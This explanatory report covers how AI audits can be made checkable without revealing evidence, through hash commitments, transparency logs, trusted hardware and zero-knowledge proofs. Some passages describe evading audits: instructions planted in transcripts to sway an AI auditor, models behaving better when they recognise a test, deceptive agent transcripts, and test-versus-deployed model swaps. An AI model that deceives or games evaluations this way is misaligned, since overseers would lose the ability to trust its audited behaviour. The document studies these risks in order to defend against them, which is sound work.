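The largest such system is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, but a hacked or careless issuer could issue a false one. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs, where website owners can watch for any they did not request. The log operator returns a signed timestamp for each certificate, which is evidence against the operator if the certificate never appears in the log. *Right to History* (2026) notes that these logs now protect billions of certificates, and that a log of 80 million events would need only 3 KB of proof.

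Software developers use a similar log called Rekor, which the Sigstore project runs for signatures on programs. Several large software repositories have adopted Sigstore's signing tools, and NVIDIA's catalogue began using them for AI models in July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. Somebody still has to read the log, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) advises developers to watch it continuously for releases they did not make.

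An operator could also show different versions of a log to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is to have outside witnesses compare and sign the log's state. Sigstore's announcement *Rekor v2 GA* described such witnessing as planned. It also said that Sigstore would eventually shut down its 2025 log after starting a new one, and advised users to store the proofs with their own files. An auditor who expects questions in ten years should also store the proofs this way.

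For an AI audit, the log entry could contain the root, the date, and the names of the company and the auditor, without revealing anything about the transcripts. If the company then gave the auditor one root and a regulator a different one, somebody would notice.

### Anthropic's ledger of sealed findings

At least one AI company already publishes commitments, though for software flaws rather than audit evidence. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so they could not safely describe most of them. They acknowledged that this made their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published hashes of some of their reports and promised to reveal each one within 135 days of notifying the software's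 maintainers.

Anthropic's (2026) ledger had 7,349 commitments by 2 November. When Anthropic reveals a finding, readers can download the file and check its hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the file includes the flaw's description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity rating it had when Anthropic computed the hash. If a reviewer later changes the rating, readers can see both the old and new ratings. Anthropic also keeps withdrawn commitments on the list, so it cannot silently drop claims that turned out to be wrong.

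The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a listed date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A trusted timestamp would remove this doubt. Outsiders have also questioned whether Anthropic opens its commitments on time. Because the hashes were public, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could count ten undisclosed findings already past Anthropic's 90-day window and 168 more approaching it (Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He also thought the policy's extensions and exceptions made it unclear, so the ten may not have broken it.

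### Proposals for AI audits and training

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the prototype closest to an audit. The auditor is an AI model that runs on isolated hardware and reads a company's private files. Before the audit starts, the company hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. Each time the auditor requests a file, both sides add the request and the answer to a hash chain and sign the result. If a file does not match the list, the audit stops.

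An outsider can ask the auditor up to about 40 questions and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so the answers can reveal no more than 80 bits about the files. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, which he treated as private.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public log for funding agencies that use AI to score applications. An applicant who disputed a score could check that the agency had evaluated the right file and had not altered the result.

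Other researchers want to apply commitments to training, where a company might later misstate which data it used. *Atlas* (2025) describes software that keeps signed records of each change to the data and the model in an append-only log. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that records such details automatically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in their memory, and estimates that making this possible would take one to five years. *OVIG* (2026) commits to the starting model and the training data before training begins, then uses randomness generated later to choose which parts of the training to recheck.

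| System | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | In wide use |
| Rekor | Signatures on software and some AI models | In wide use |
| Anthropic's ledger | Unpublished reports of software flaws | In use since 2026 |
| Agentic Witnessing | Which files an AI auditor received, and in what order | Prototype |
| Log of AI grant evaluations | The application, the output and the approved model | Proposal |
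| Hashes saved by chips | Parts of a model during training | Proposal |

No AI company appears to have published a cryptographic commitment to the evidence it showed an outside evaluator. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, because an ordinary laptop could hash 10,000 transcripts of normal length in seconds.

### Why a sealed set can still be incomplete

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a published hash can prove only that a file existed in a particular form by a certain time and has not changed since. If the company's export tool had stripped the model's reasoning from every transcript, the root would have been computed from the stripped versions, and all 400 proofs would still work.

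The root also cannot show that the set is complete. A company that held back 200 deceptive transcripts could still build a valid tree from the other 10,000. Likewise, a commitment could not have revealed documents the CIA never supplied to the Senate's reading room.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no improvement in the cryptography can reveal, from the log alone, an entry the company left out. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its AI agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval, and the company leaves that email out of the log. The two logs are identical, including every hash and signature. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so if they accept the claim, they will be wrong in the second. The proof assumes only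 that the company writes the log and can omit an entry.

Disproving the claim is easier. If the record shows an email and a complete list of approvals has none for it, the claim is false, whatever other records are missing. Sealed records are therefore better for exposing a violation than for confirming that there were none. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator, but this check can only cover entries that the system wrote. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that separate rules must specify which records should exist.

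AI agents are especially prone to this problem because the software that runs an agent usually writes the only record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (2026) found this in all sixteen agent frameworks it examined. In a test from the same project, summarised by Zhao, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' logs. A hash chain over the software's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

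### Reading the files, and opening them later

A proof that transcript 4,127 was in the set does not show that the auditor opened it. Rowstron's hash chain comes closer, since it records every file the AI auditor received. A company laptop could keep a similar log of which files a human auditor opened and for how long. Neither record would show that the auditor understood the files. A company could also plant instructions in a file to influence an AI auditor's verdict. Rowstron's system cannot fully prevent this, but the chain would preserve evidence of what the auditor read.

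The full log of the AI auditor's reasoning is also encrypted with the audited company's key, so an outsider needs the company's help to read it. Every scheme here has some version of this problem, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. If the company deletes the 10,000 transcripts, the auditor still has the 32-byte hash but no transcripts to check against it.

The cause may be innocent. Privacy law might require the company to delete a customer's chats, or an engineer might move the files to a new database that stores line breaks differently. The move would make every transcript fail the check even though no words had changed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this dependence on exact copies as a key drawback of cryptographic methods. The company and the auditor can reduce the risk by agreeing on a standard file format before they hash anything.

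### Making omission and loss more costly

Companies could start committing to their logs long before an audit. A company that published a root of its agent logs every hour could not remove an embarrassing session without detection when the auditors arrived three months later. It would have had to leave the session out at the time, before it knew what the auditors would look for. Numbering sessions consecutively would help expose such omissions.

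*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests a stricter design, in which the software blocks an agent's action until it has safely stored a record of the decision. This prevents accidental gaps, but a company could still run an agent outside the software.

Records from other sources can help reveal deliberate gaps in a log. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the company's mail server shows four. The auditor then knows where to look, but the mismatch does not prove that the agent broke a rule, because a person using the same account might have sent the fourth email. A mail server run by another team at the same company is also only partly independent. *Notarized Agents* (2026) discusses having the services that receive an agent's actions issue receipts for them. It suggests sending each receipt to several independent logs so that one dishonest operator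 could not hide it alone.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies account for their computing power, which would limit how much undeclared training or testing they could do. They also want bounties for whistleblowers, who may know about a missing file that was never logged. But they doubt that auditors can rule out every omission, since an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick and leave very little trace.

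Storing encrypted copies with several custodians would protect against loss. The parties could split the key among the company, the auditor and an escrow agent so that any two could open the files together and the company would have no veto.

The contract should also specify what happens when the company cannot open a file. A simple rule would be to count every missing transcript as deceptive. If the company failed to produce 5 of the 394 transcripts the auditor had passed, the deceptive count would rise from 6 to 11 and the rate from 1.5% to about 2.8%. The company would gain nothing by losing a transcript that made it look bad. Deletions required by privacy law could be exempt if the company recorded each one when it happened.

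## Can hardware or mathematical proof show that an audit test was run as reported?

A company that has committed to its files cannot change them undetected, but the commitment does not show where a test score came from. The company could have run the auditor's questions on a better-behaved model, or skipped those likely to produce unfavorable results. Two technologies can tie a score to a particular model and test without revealing the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering it. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs.

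### How hardware attestation works

The owner of a computer can normally read its memory and change its programs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts its own memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Hardware attestation lets someone far away check what is running inside the TEE.

1. The company and the auditor agree on the software that will run the test, and each computes its hash.
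2. The processor loads the software into the TEE and hashes the code and settings. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The auditor sends a new random number, called a nonce.
4. The processor signs a report with a secret key that software is not supposed to be able to extract: report = Sign(measurement ‖ nonce ‖ extra data).
5. The chip maker has signed a certificate for that key, so the auditor can follow a chain of signatures from the report to the maker's public root certificate.

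*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists three checks. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match the approved software, and the nonce must be the one the auditor just sent, so that nobody can replay an old report. If all three checks pass, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software.

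The extra data usually includes a public encryption key that the TEE has just created. The company encrypts its model with this key, and the auditor does the same with the questions. Only the software in that TEE can decrypt the model and the questions.

The measurement covers only what the TEE loaded at the start. If the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are loaded later, the report needs a separate hash for them. Attestation also doesn't show whether the software is correct. If the approved scoring script contains a mistake, the TEE will still produce a validly signed report with the wrong score.

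### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete design for an audit. It assumes that the company will not share its weights, that the auditor will share its questions only with a regulator, and that neither the company nor the auditor trusts the owner of the machines. The protocol has three steps.

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the company loads it into one that compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. The TEE signs a report with the hashes of both versions, which shows that the small model came from the large one.
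2. **Audit.** The company loads the model into a new TEE, and the auditor loads the questions and the scoring code. The TEE runs them in a sandbox so that they cannot interfere with the software that writes the report. It then releases one overall result, along with a signed report that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions. Both go into a public log.
3. **Use.** When a member of the public sends a prompt, another TEE checks that the model it has loaded matches the audited hash, and shuts down if it does not. The user receives the reply with a report that links it to the audit.

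A user who received a harmful reply could later show a regulator that an audited model had produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. It ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, with each weight compressed to about 4 bits. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). They also ran the same prompts on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

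| | TEE, 4 processor cores | 4 cores, no TEE | 8 cores, no TEE | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The run with a TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the run on the same number of cores without one. The paper's headline figure is that its audits cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that figure matches the run without a TEE. At the paper's prices, the TEE run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

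This is still cheap for an audit. A test with 400 questions, at 500 tokens per question and answer, would take about 30 hours and cost $12 in the TEE, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. But the TEE would be too slow for much larger models.

The compression is a bigger problem, because the attested score belongs to the compressed model, which might refuse more or fewer dangerous requests than the original. The preparation report proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. The 4-bit model gave noticeably fewer correct answers than the 16-bit one, though this was partly because the two runs allowed different lengths of text. The rates of toxic replies were almost the same, at 12 and 13 out of 500.

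The threat model covers attackers on the network, who can intercept, change or fake messages, and attackers with control of the machine, who might copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues do not try to stop anyone from blocking the audit. They also have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware would let readers choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the model.

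The single overall result limits what anyone can dispute later. A separate AI classifier decided which replies were toxic, and someone who disagreed with it would need to read the 12 replies. The TEE has no permanent storage, so the replies disappear when it shuts down. The parties could have the TEE encrypt them and send them to a custodian first.

### Testing larger models

The GPU TEEs that Schnabl and colleagues considered could not spread a model over several chips, but GPU TEEs could do so a year later. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran in TEEs across eight Nvidia GPUs, with a tool that copied out its internal activity for an auditor to study. The TEEs added 33% to 38% to the test's running time, compared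 with 5% to 7% in normal use.

The difference comes from how the processor controls the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions, which the software normally records once and then replays with a single command. The inspection tool cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately, and a TEE encrypts this traffic. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with inspection, and 2.168 seconds with inspection inside a TEE. Inspection therefore added almost twice as much time as the TEE did. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells TEE hosting, so they have an interest in showing that TEEs perform well.

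*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard way to give evaluators such internal signals while limiting how much of this information can leave, so that nobody could reconstruct the model from it.

AI companies have started to try TEEs for evaluation. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small trial in which Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called double-blind evaluations, in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the company cannot see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. Google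 risked little because the model was small and from the previous year, but it was a real commercial model rather than a stand-in.

### Why evaluators need secrets too

The confidentiality limits in most audit agreements protect the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators also need protection from the company, and that existing arrangements rarely provide it.

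They define the problem with sets. P is the information one side wants to keep private, and R is the information it requires from the other side. The subscript M stands for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty). The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either). For example, an evaluator might need to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, which the owner would prefer to hide, while the owner might want to see test questions that the evaluator needs to keep secret.

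Evaluators have several reasons to keep their tests secret. If the questions end up in the company's training data, the next model may score well from memory. If the company knows how evaluators measure success, it can train the model to satisfy the measure. Questions about cyberattacks or other security threats may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, whose organisers tried OpenAI's o3 only on their "semi-private" questions. Running the fully private ones through OpenAI's own service could have exposed them.

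Embedded evaluators may have even less privacy, because they write and run their tests on the company's devices. Transluce and OpenAI have not published any rule on whether OpenAI may look at Transluce's tests before they run.

Secret questions make a finding harder to contest. A company with a bad score could reasonably ask whether the questions were ambiguous, and the evaluator could hardly answer without showing some of them. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions before the test and open it once the questions are no longer in use. Until then, a neutral expert could read them in confidence. The company also has a legitimate reason to care what evaluators run, since a long series of queries could be an attempt to copy the model. An agreed limit on what leaves the TEE deals with most of that worry.

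### A language model that reads the records

A TEE can also run a language model that reads the company's records. In this proposal, the company and the auditor choose a publicly available model that both can examine. They sign a plan that fixes the prompts, the code, the records that go in and the form of the answer that may come out. The company sends its records in encrypted form, the model reads them inside the TEE, and a simple program releases only an answer in the agreed form. Rowstron's AI auditor works in much the same way.

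For the company with 10,000 agent transcripts, the plan could have the model label every transcript as deceptive or honest under a written definition and release only the number labeled deceptive. A number from 0 to 10,000 carries at most log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 bits of information, so the company would know in advance how little could leak. The auditor would not need a sample, and no outsider would read a transcript.

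Even if the attestation passed every check, the total would be only as accurate as the model's labels. Suppose 150 transcripts are deceptive, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would report about 233 deceptive transcripts (135 correctly flagged and 98 wrongly flagged), or 2.3% instead of 1.5%, and around four in ten of the flags would be false.

The company therefore needs a way to appeal. It could submit context to argue that a flagged transcript was innocent, and the model would judge that context inside the TEE, using a prompt that both sides had signed. A public list of appeals, including failed ones, would show whether the company kept rewording its explanation until the model accepted it.

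The company could also cheat by planting instructions in a transcript that make the model label that transcript honest. Because the model is public, the company can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that works. Using a secret model would prevent this, but the company would then have to worry that the model's answers might covertly leak information.

The biggest weakness is that the TEE reads whatever the company sends it. An embedded evaluator could help by connecting the TEE directly to the company's live systems during a visit, then returning every few months to check that it was still connected. The TEE would do routine reading between visits, and the evaluator could spend each visit looking for questions nobody had thought to ask.

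### When the audited company owns the machines

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which between them affected server processors from Intel and AMD. Someone with access to the machine and fairly cheap equipment could read protected data and, in some cases, obtain the secret keys used to sign attestation reports. With such a key, they could sign a report for software that never ran. TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation depends partly on the processor beside the GPU.

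Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access. This leaves whoever runs the machines responsible for guarding them. That October, *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concluded that TEEs add a useful layer of defence but are not secure enough against a "hostile administrator" making a targeted, active attack.

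A bank that rents a TEE from a cloud company can probably accept this risk, because the cloud company has little reason to attack it. An auditor faces more risk if the audited company owns the machines, employs the administrators and wants a good score. In the double-blind trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but the hardware would have protected the evaluators less against Google than against an outside attacker.

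One remedy is to run the test on machines that belong to somebody else, but the company's encrypted weights would then sit in a building it does not control, where the same attacks could expose them. The parties could instead put the machines in a neutral data centre with seals, cameras and staff from both sides, so that each could see whether the other had touched the hardware. This would remove much of the convenience of remote attestation.

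### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can use the proof to check that the program ran and output 5, without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In an AI audit, the secret numbers would be the model's weights and the output would be its replies.

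Checking a long calculation can be far quicker than repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

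A(B*r*) = C*r*

This takes 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 4,000, that is 48 million instead of 64 billion. If the checker does the arithmetic modulo a prime *p* and picks *r* at random, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For a prime near 2³¹, that limit is about one in two billion.

Modern proof systems use a related but more elaborate check called sumcheck. The company first commits to the weights and the intermediate values of the calculation. The random challenges come from hashes of those commitments, so the company cannot choose convenient ones. Anyone can check the finished proof later without questioning the company. Extra random values hide the weights.

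In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated accuracy or fairness score on public data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) went further with a system called ZKAudit. One part proves that a company trained a hidden model honestly on a hidden dataset it had committed to. The other lets an auditor choose a function of the data and weights, such as a count of copyrighted images, and proves that the answer is correct. However, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect whether someone tampered with the training data beforehand.

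### From days to seconds

These early methods were far too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take 18 days. As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described such proofs as prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

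This was out of date by November. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At its average speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number.

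The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proved the computation for 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. By Solberg's comparison, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token. The speedup is large but much smaller than the 18-day estimate would suggest, because that estimate assumed a separate proof for every token.

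Proofs are now practical for a modest audit. If an auditor asks 400 questions and each fits in 1,024 tokens along with its answer, FlashProve would need about an hour on one GPU at 110 tokens per second. The proofs would fill 7.5 GB, and checking them one after another would take just under two hours. Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, it took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a single 512-token challenge.

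### What the new proofs leave out

AI companies run their models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and software. FlashProve and Sable require exact arithmetic, so they prove the results of a slightly different model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

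Many of these disagreements are probably harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But an auditor who measures a deception rate of 1.5% cannot ignore a difference of that size, and so should test both the whole-number version and the original and report both rates.

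The two systems also differ in how much of a reply they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token, according to Solberg. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but with a looser test. Sable covers the whole reply, including random choices between words, but only up to 16,384 tokens, and an AI agent's transcript can be much longer.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model. A 400-question audit would produce only a fiftieth of that number, but a company would be unlikely to accept the risk. FlashProve does hide the weights. It includes computer-checked proofs of its main security properties, but does not guarantee that the paper, those proofs and the running code all match.

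Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof about a whole-number version of a model is not a proof about the model customers use. His alternative leaves the original model unchanged, records its calculations and proves a random sample of them, with an allowance for rounding. He designed it to catch companies that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. With the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

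That makes the default a poor fit for safety audits, in which changing one word could turn an admission into a denial. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation, but would still not protect against a one-word change. So far, Song has proved complete samples mainly for much smaller models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters, for which the proof took 450 seconds.

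### Trust, cost and the next ten years

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what readers must trust | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Added cost | 5% to 7% in normal use, and about a third with internal inspection | FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the computing of a normal run |
| Largest model | About 744 billion parameters | 400 billion, with about 17 billion in use per token |
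| What it can cover | Any software the parties agree on, including long agent sessions | Short texts from a whole-number version of the model |
| What readers need in ten years | The signed report, the approved software and the maker's certificates | The proof, the commitment to the model and the checking program |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits when others must be able to recheck the evidence without trusting any hardware, and TEEs when the parties do trust the hardware. For continuous, high-volume work, it favors verifying only a sample of the computations. The newer figures support much the same recommendations, although zero-knowledge proofs now work on far larger models.

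Hardware evidence and mathematical proof hold up differently over time. If somebody extracts a chip's signing key in 2030, they could forge a report and date it 2026. A public log would expose the forgery, because the report would be missing from the 2026 entries. The log would not help if the company already had the key in 2026, because it could have logged a forged report then. Readers would have to judge an old report by what researchers had since learned about that chip.

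A mathematical proof has no signing key to steal, and Solberg points out that anyone can check it at any time without the weights. It could still lose its value if someone breaks the hash function or finds a flaw in the proof system. Such discoveries are coming faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped seriously weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No working product depended on HAWK, but an auditor who wants a record to last ten years should probably use both methods, or at least two different hash functions.

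In either case, somebody also has to keep the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. A valid proof that a model scored 98.5% on a test would mean very little in 2036 if nobody knew what questions were on the test.

### The code in Banbury and the code in the network

Even a perfect proof about a tested model does not show that customers use that model. Britain faced this problem with telecoms equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined its products for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2015 a board led by British officials published yearly reports on its work.

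The reviewers had unusual access, including to Huawei's source code, the text that its programmers write. But phone networks run compiled software, which a computer produces from that text. To confirm that this software came from the source code they had been given, the reviewers had to compile the code themselves and get exactly the same file that Huawei sent to its customers. For years they mostly could not, because Huawei's process for building its software was too disorderly to repeat.

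In 2019 the board reported that, after much work, the centre could do this for only one product, and no British operator had yet installed that version. The board could not be confident that the code the reviewers had read was the code running in British networks. The officials blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state was responsible for the defects, but the running code would have been just as unverified if someone had caused the problem deliberately.

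In AI audits too, the model tested may differ from the model sold, and companies may have a motive for this. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company could do better by submitting a cautious version for testing and selling a more useful one. Hardware attestation depends on the step that failed in Banbury, which was rebuilding the approved software from its source code. An auditor who cannot do this cannot tell which software the hardware's measurement represents.

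A hash of the weights would not reveal configuration drift either, since it would stay the same even if the company switched off every filter. A TEE can include the filters and hidden instructions in its report, as the third step of Attestable Audits does for the model, but only if the company also serves its customers from TEEs.

Proofs could cover a sample of the replies that customers receive. Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as producing it normally, so proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the company's computing bill. A public random value, drawn after the replies had gone out, could determine which ones to prove. The company would have to store the replies until then. Because they came from the floating-point model, some genuine replies would fail a strict check, so the parties would have to agree in advance how many failures to accept. This would not help with a model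 that only the company's staff use, because nobody outside would have a reply to check.

### Interviews, judgement and the choice of tests

Much of an auditor's work, such as METR's interviews at Anthropic, is not a computation. A TEE could sign a recording of an interview to prove that nobody had edited it, but it could not prove that the interviewee remembered correctly or told the truth.

A proof also cannot settle questions of judgement. If two people disagree about whether an agent lied or made a mistake, a proof can show which definition of lying the scoring program applied, but not whether that definition was right. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, so a proof that a model gave 400 honest answers in a test does not show that it would have been honest with a customer.

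The choice of which test to report may be the easiest thing to abuse. Suppose a model answers deceptively 1.5% of the time, and the company runs a 400-question test. The test has about a 6% chance of recording two or fewer deceptive answers. If the company runs 20 such tests with new questions, the chance that at least one will look that good is about 71%. The company could publish the best one with a valid proof and never mention the others. An auditor can prevent this by registering the plan in advance, starting the test personally and requiring every run to appear in a public log.

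METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic relied on both benchmarks and human judgment. Anthropic could have run the benchmarks for its unreleased models in a TEE on someone else's machines and published the signed reports without revealing the models. But METR judged how much AI had contributed to the speed-up by weighing interviews and ambiguous data, and neither hardware nor a mathematical proof could have confirmed that judgment.

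## How should others weigh or dispute a finding whose evidence is withheld?

Most people who read an audit finding have only the auditor's conclusion, perhaps a note about redactions, and whatever the company says in reply. How much the conclusion should change their minds depends on how likely the auditor was to find a problem if one existed. Readers can rarely judge that without the evidence, and usually only the company has the files needed to dispute the finding.

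### What "no flaw found" is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safeguards have a serious flaw, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Among 100 such companies, 20 would have a flaw, and the other 80 would all get a clean report.

Suppose a reader expects 20 of 100 audited companies to have a flaw. An auditor who catches 80% of flaws reports 16 and misses 4. That leaves 84 clean reports, 4 of them wrong, so the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 4 ÷ 84, or about 5%. If the companies choose what the auditor sees, and the auditor catches only 30% of flaws, the auditor reports 6 and misses 14. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is then 14 ÷ 94, or about 15%, which is not much lower than the reader's initial 20%.

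If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the audit and *d* is the share of flaws the auditor catches, then

chance of a flaw after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Both auditors would publish the same sentence, so a reader who can't tell which kind of audit took place needs an estimate between 5% and 15%. If the two kinds seem equally likely, the average detection rate is 55% and the formula gives about 10%.

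The 10% figure is too low if flawed companies are more likely to select the evidence the auditor sees. Suppose all 20 flawed companies do so and the other 80 show the auditor everything. The auditor again misses 14 flaws and issues 94 clean reports, so the chance that a clean report is wrong returns to 15%, even though most companies were open. A reader therefore needs to know whether the auditor could choose the evidence at the company in question. The industry's general reputation for openness is a poor substitute.

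Real detection rates are hard to measure. Researchers can train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors find it, and Anthropic cited such trials in its 2025 report on sabotage risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials showed little about whether auditors would catch rarer or subtler ones. Auditors who find 80% of planted flaws might find a much smaller share of real ones.

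### What does silence tell a reader?

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should treat withheld evidence as bad news. In their models, buyers know the seller has the evidence, and they can check whatever the seller discloses, so the seller can stay silent but can't lie.

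Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its score for free. If they all stay silent, readers assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent companies average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues down the scale until readers take silence to mean the lowest possible score.

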